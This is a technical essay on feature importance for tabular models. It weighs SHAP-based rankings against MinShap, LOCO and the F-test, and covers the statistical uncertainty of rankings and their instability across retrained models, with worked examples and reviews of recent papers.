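| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
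| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values attribute more than a quarter of what the features explain to x₂, but deleting x₁ and x₂ together would not reduce the amount explained. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that such nonzero values for irrelevant features undermine the use of Shapley values for selecting features. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) question the underlying axioms. They see no clear reason why a feature's importance in the full model should depend on every smaller model.

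MinShap replaces the average with the minimum, so it keeps a feature only if the feature is useful in every order. In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 rows, it selected the right features more accurately than the lasso, a test based on retraining without each feature, and a test based on the covariance of residuals. Its selections were also more stable than those of the retraining test. Running the retraining test on many subsamples and keeping the features it selected most often closed most of the gap, but took much longer.

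MinShap assumes that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Interactions can violate this assumption. If the outcome is the product of two independent features with mean zero, neither reduces the squared error alone, so each has a minimum contribution of zero, even though both are needed to predict the outcome. Unless the user accepts an approximation, MinShap also has to fit a model for each step of each feature order it samples, which is about 1,000 models for 50 orders of 20 features.

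Marginal SHAP values avoid the mistake in the chain example if the model uses only x₃, since x₁ and x₂ then get zero. The mistake remains when a model spreads its weight over redundant features. In the earlier duplication example, the version with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75 gives x₁ a score of 0.80 and each copy a score of 0.60. We can drop either copy without losing accuracy if we retrain the model. But dropping both copies, the two lowest-ranked features, adds 2.25 to the mean squared error, while dropping the top-ranked x₁ adds 1.

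### Retraining without the feature

The direct way to find out whether we can drop a feature is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models' errors on new data. Researchers call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". It failed as a general ranking in the SAGE experiments because it gives each of two duplicate features a score of zero. Zero is the right score for deciding whether we can drop one of them, but after dropping it we have to test the other again.

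The best importance measure depends on the decision. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) recommend LOCO for deciding whether an extra measurement is worth collecting, and a model trained on one feature alone for judging whether that cheap measurement could replace the others. They recommend Shapley-based scores for dividing credit among several correlated measurements of the same thing.

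They also give an example in which all three differ. The outcome is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. Each feature is useless alone. Retraining without Q does not reduce performance, retraining without W reduces it by 1, and retraining without Z reduces it by 1 − ρ², because Q partly replaces Z. The Shapley value of Q is still positive, since Q improves the prediction when W is known and Z is not.

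Few experiments have tested mean absolute SHAP values for selecting features. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) compared them with SAGE and Shapley effects on simulated data with six relevant features. They trained XGBoost on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and checked whether the six highest-ranked features were the relevant ones. With 100 cases of the rarer outcome per feature, all three methods almost always missed at least one relevant feature. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects usually found all six, while SHAP rarely did.

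This counts against SHAP, but the cause is unclear. SHAP ignores the true outcomes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Shapley effects ignore them too. The SHAP results came from the group's earlier study, and a difference in how the two studies calculated the scores may have contributed. All the models separated the two classes almost perfectly, so the choice of method affected whether the right features were identified but had little effect on prediction.

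An easier test is to remove only a few features. *Strategic inputs* (2025) kept the top 80% of features, ranked by a Shapley-based method or permutation importance. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average across five classification datasets. This is weak evidence that the ranking was right, because many datasets have enough redundant features to lose 20% of them with little effect on accuracy.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, compared 15 ways of selecting features on 71 real datasets by training five kinds of model on the selected features. Scores from random forests and single decision trees were among the best for prediction. The F-test, a simple statistical test of one feature at a time, offered the best balance of accuracy, speed, stability and resistance to added noise columns. The benchmark did not include ranking by mean absolute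 SHAP value, so it doesn't settle how well such a ranking selects features. Anyone who uses one for this should at least compare it with the F-test, which takes almost no time to run.

A SHAP ranking can still save work by suggesting which features to test first. With 50 features, retraining without each of the ten lowest-ranked in turn takes ten runs instead of 50. We would drop the feature whose removal raises the error on held-out data least, recompute the ranking and repeat until that error starts to rise. Strongly correlated features should also be tested as a group, since removing any one of them may barely change the error even if removing them all raises it substantially. The final model needs a test set not used in these choices, because picking the best of many retrained models makes its error look smaller than it is.

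## Does the ranking survive new data and a retrained model?

A feature's score is an average over a sample of rows, so other rows would give a slightly different score. It also describes one model, and a new training sample or random seed would produce another. Suppose a feature's absolute SHAP values vary over rows with standard deviation s, and its score varies over retrained models with standard deviation τ. The score from one model and n rows then has a variance of about

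τ² + s²/n

Explaining more rows reduces only the second term. With s = 0.4, τ = 0.05 and 10,000 rows, the error bar is ±0.008 if it is based on the rows alone and ±0.10 if it also allows for retraining.

### Averaging over a sample of rows

If the model and background are fixed and the SHAP values are exact, a feature's score has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of its absolute SHAP values and n is the number of cases averaged. In the second fever-and-cough tree, which adds 10 points for a cough, fever has a score of 20 and cough 25. For both symptoms s is 10, so with 100 randomly chosen patients, each score has a standard error of 1.

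To check the order of two features, we should subtract their absolute SHAP values within each row and average the differences. For the four kinds of patient, cough's lead over fever is 5, 25, −15 and 5, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 14. With 100 patients, the 95% interval for the mean lead is 5 ± 2.8, so cough clearly ranks first. With 25 patients, the interval is 5 ± 5.5, which includes zero, so the order is uncertain.

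Ranking features with close scores correctly takes far more rows. If two features score 0.50 and 0.48, and the difference between their values in each row has a standard deviation of 0.4, 50 rows give the right order about 64% of the time, 100 rows 69%, 300 rows 81% and 600 rows 89%. A measured lead of 0.02 only becomes statistically significant at about 1,500 rows.

The estimated standard error can be far too small for rare effects. The earlier feature, for example, has a SHAP value of 10 or −10 in 1% of rows and 0 in the rest, so a sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare rows. The feature then scores 0 with an estimated standard error of 0, and bootstrapping (redrawing rows from the same sample) can't reveal the problem. The formula also assumes independent rows, so if patients contribute several rows each, we should resample whole patients.

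*φ-Table* adds confidence intervals to the usual ranking, but they are for regression coefficients rather than SHAP scores. It fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using the top-ranked features, and reports an interval for each coefficient. The coefficient shows whether a feature tends to raise or lower the prediction, not how important the feature is. In the model 3(x₁² − 1) + x₂, with independent standard normal features, x₁ has a SHAP score of 2.9 and x₂ has a score of 0.8. But the regression coefficient of x₁ is zero, because large positive and large negative values of x₁ both raise the prediction. The intervals also don't account for the features having first been chosen from the ranking.

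### The kink at zero

Taking the absolute value causes no special difficulty if we know the SHAP values exactly. If we only have estimates, errors around a large SHAP value mostly cancel, but errors around zero all raise the score, as happened with KernelSHAP. Statisticians usually correct for such errors using the slope of the function they are averaging. The absolute value has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it, but it has no slope at zero, where many features have some of their SHAP values.

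Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address this problem for a more ambitious target, the mean absolute SHAP value of the true regression function. This function gives the average outcome for each combination of feature values. Both the unknown function and its marginal SHAP values have to be estimated. The resulting interval describes the process that generated the data, so it doesn't apply to the ranking of a particular trained model.

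Fitting a model and averaging its absolute SHAP values gives a biased estimate, and the bias generally shrinks too slowly for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the estimated regression function. With these corrections, small errors in either estimate affect the score only through their squares and products, which are much smaller than the errors themselves.

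The corrections need a slope, so they replace |φ| with the smooth function

|φ| × tanh(β|φ|)

This is zero at φ = 0 and almost equal to |φ| when β|φ| is large. With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 counts as 0.5, but 0.05 counts as only 0.023. β has to grow with the sample size to remove this distortion, but if it grows too fast, the curve becomes nearly as sharp as the original kink and the corrections stop working. Mean squared SHAP values have no kink, so they need no smoothing and tolerate larger errors in the estimates.

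Under these conditions, Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the probability that a 95% interval contains the true score approaches 95% as the sample grows. If a feature has no effect, the normal approximation behind the interval fails, and they suggest setting a minimum width.

Their simulations measure the error in the estimated SHAP values of one feature out of five, not coverage in finite samples. With 20,000 rows, the mean squared error was 0.141 for the corrected method and 0.288 for an uncorrected one. Part of the gain may come from how the data were used, because the corrected method used all the data for both estimation steps while the uncorrected one split the data in half between them.

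The theorem assumes that hybrid rows are not too much more common than matching real rows. For two normally distributed features, this holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, though Whitehouse and colleagues call the assumption mild. The theorem therefore doesn't cover strongly correlated features, whose order is usually most in doubt.

### Two equally good models

Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1, and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. One training run produces 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, and another produces 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂. Each model's mean squared error is only 0.0008 above the minimum of 1, so no realistic test set could show which is better. But the first model gives x₁ and x₂ marginal scores of 0.96 and 0.64, and the second reverses them.

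With 10,000 explained rows, the 95% interval for x₁'s lead in the first model is 0.32 ± 0.005. That interval is correct for the first model, but retraining can change the lead to −0.32.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain how boosting can create such imbalances. If the first tree happens to split on x₁, it removes much of the signal the two features share, leaving less for x₂ to explain in later trees. In their simplified theory, x₁ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as x₂, or 5.3 times at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. The measured ratios for XGBoost at that correlation were much lower, at 2.0 for single-split trees, 1.3 at depth 3 and 1.9 at depth 6. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the imbalance tends to average out.

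### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of such features can't have all of these properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

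The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is stable, it places x₁ above x₂ for every model, including one that scores x₂ higher, so it is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

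If two models rank a pair of features differently, no single strict order can match both. This holds for any importance measure, not only SHAP, and doesn't require the features to be correlated. In practice, it matters how often retraining produces such disagreements. If two features have the same effect and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher half the time, so two models disagree about them 50% of the time. Caraker and colleagues call this a coin flip, but real features rarely have exactly equal effects.

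They simulated what happens when the effects differ. The table shows how often two retrained models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |

At moderate correlations, a small difference was enough to settle the order. The result at 0.90 is less certain, because another simulation in the same paper showed no reversals at that correlation once the effects differed by 0.2 (weights of 1.1 and 0.9). The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

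Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional SHAP values don't avoid the impossibility when two features have equal effects. That is true of the strict order, but conditional values can make the disagreement much smaller. In the example with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the conditional scores are 0.807 and 0.801, which a reader would reasonably call a tie. Their experiments don't test this because they used the SHAP package's interventional setting, which computes marginal values.

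### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed solution, DASH, is to give up completeness. It trains several models with different seeds, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the models, and reports a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to be reliable. The deployed model stays unchanged, and the only extra work is training and explaining the other models.

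In a simulation with groups of five correlated features, two single models ranked 16% to 19% of the feature pairs within a group in opposite orders. Bootstrapping one model's SHAP values left this rate unchanged, as expected, because it gives no information about how another model would rank the features. Averaging over 25 models cut the rate to between 3% and 4%.

To limit reversals to 5%, the number of models has to be about

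2.7 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gap is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For two measurements of tumor size in a breast cancer dataset, the ratio was about 0.15, which calls for 120 models. In the experiment, 30% of comparisons still reversed with 25 models and none did with 50, so the formula is only a rough guide.

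An averaged ranking describes the training procedure, so someone who has to explain a decision by the deployed model still needs that model's own SHAP values, even if retraining would change them. Changing only the seed leaves the training data the same. If those data happen to favor x₁ slightly, averaging over enough seeds will rank x₁ first with high confidence, even though another training sample might favor x₂. To cover both sources of variation, we have to resample the training data as well as change the seed.

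### Twenty retrained freight models

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* measured ranking stability on real data. Its models use 47 features to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air rather than by truck or ship. The study trained six kinds of model with 20 random seeds each, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, and compared the rankings for all 190 pairs of seeds within each kind.

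| Model | Rank correlation, all 47 features | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.917 | – |
| Two tree ensembles | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| Small neural network | – | 0.38 |

The overlap is defined as in the earlier study of background size, so two top-five lists score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three. The average would be 0.80 if 40% of the pairs had the same top five and the rest differed by one feature.

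The linear model is more stable than the tree ensembles when measured by correlation, but the ensembles had the most stable top fives. The two measures can disagree because the correlation covers all 47 positions, and most of the features have scores near zero, so tiny changes can reorder them. If the top five never changed and the other 42 were shuffled at random, the correlation would average only 0.29. If the top five traded places with the next five, the correlation would be 0.99 and the top-five overlap would be 0. The overlap is therefore the more useful measure for someone who will act on the first few features.

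These figures mix several sources of variation. Each seed also changed the train-test split, and the scores came from KernelSHAP on only 100 shipments, with 25 cluster centers as background. Noise from these steps may account for some of the instability, especially near the bottom of the ranking. But any two training sets shared about 80% of their rows, so entirely new data could change the rankings more.

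Different kinds of model ranked features differently even after the study averaged their scores over seeds. The average overlap between their top five features was 0.44, although their accuracies all lay between 83% and 87%. Replacing a model's top five features with their average values changed the predicted probability by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for random features, so the rankings did reflect what each model used. The study recommends acting on features that rank at the top in every model and treating the others as hypotheses to check.

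### RoSHAP

Rankings can disagree severely when there are few rows and many features. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish two types of leukemia using 7,129 gene measurements from 72 patients. Three train-test splits gave three different sets of top genes, although all three models classified every test patient correctly.

Their method draws bootstrap samples of the training data, refits the model to each and adds up the absolute SHAP values over the rows left out. This gives each feature a distribution of scores, which RoSHAP condenses into one number:

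(share of refits with a nonzero score) × (median nonzero score)² / (standard deviation of the scores)

In a test on 600 simulated rows with 1,000 features, ten of which carried a signal, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or ten. According to the paper's results table, a single SHAP run ranked five of them in its top 12 and gave the strongest signal a score of zero.

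This is good evidence for refitting the model, but not for the formula, because the test didn't include a plain average over the same refits. Dividing by the standard deviation can produce odd rankings. A feature with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a score of 40, while one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 gets 20, though the second almost always matters more.

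The formula also penalizes features that can replace each other. Suppose each refit gives a score of 10 to one of two such features, chosen at random, and 0 to the other. Each feature then has a RoSHAP score of 0.5 × 100/5 = 10. An unrelated feature with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 18 and outranks both, even though every model relies heavily on one of the pair.

Xiang and colleagues argue that ten refits can be enough because the scores are approximately normally distributed. Their proof assumes that the SHAP values of different rows vary independently. But each refit uses one model to explain all its rows, so a feature that the model drops gets a SHAP value of zero in every row. In the example with two interchangeable features, the scores are always 0 or 10, so they are not normally distributed. The distributions are more useful than the RoSHAP score, since a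 plot with peaks at 0 and 10 shows that something is replacing the feature. The distributions only reflect variation from resampling the data, and Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the training procedure to future work.

### Imaginary rows in the leaves

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, avoid retraining. They keep a tree's splits fixed and examine how its SHAP values could change if a few extra training rows with unknown outcomes landed in its leaves. If 20 of the 60 rows in a leaf are positive, one extra row would move the leaf's output from 0.333 to between 0.328 and 0.344. If two of only five rows are positive, one extra row could move the output from 0.40 to between 0.33 and 0.50.

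With fixed splits, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. For a single tree, an algorithm can therefore find the lowest and highest possible SHAP values by placing the extra rows one at a time where they change the value most. For forests, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation that may make the intervals too wide.

In one example, a tree predicts that a patient doesn't have diabetes. With two extra rows, the size of the SHAP value ranges from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index, and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. Glucose and body mass index could swap ranks because their ranges overlap, but both stay well above age.

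Overlapping intervals don't prove that the order can change, because the two extremes may require different leaf outputs. Zhu and colleagues show how to calculate the range of the difference between two SHAP values directly, which is a better test, but their experiments use the simpler interval comparison.

The intervals are quick to compute and useful for finding explanations that depend on small leaves. They cover single predictions, and they have no confidence level because the user chooses the number of extra rows. They also can't show the reversals described above, in which retraining makes a tree split on a different feature. A feature that the tree never uses gets an interval from zero to zero, even if the next training run would put it first.
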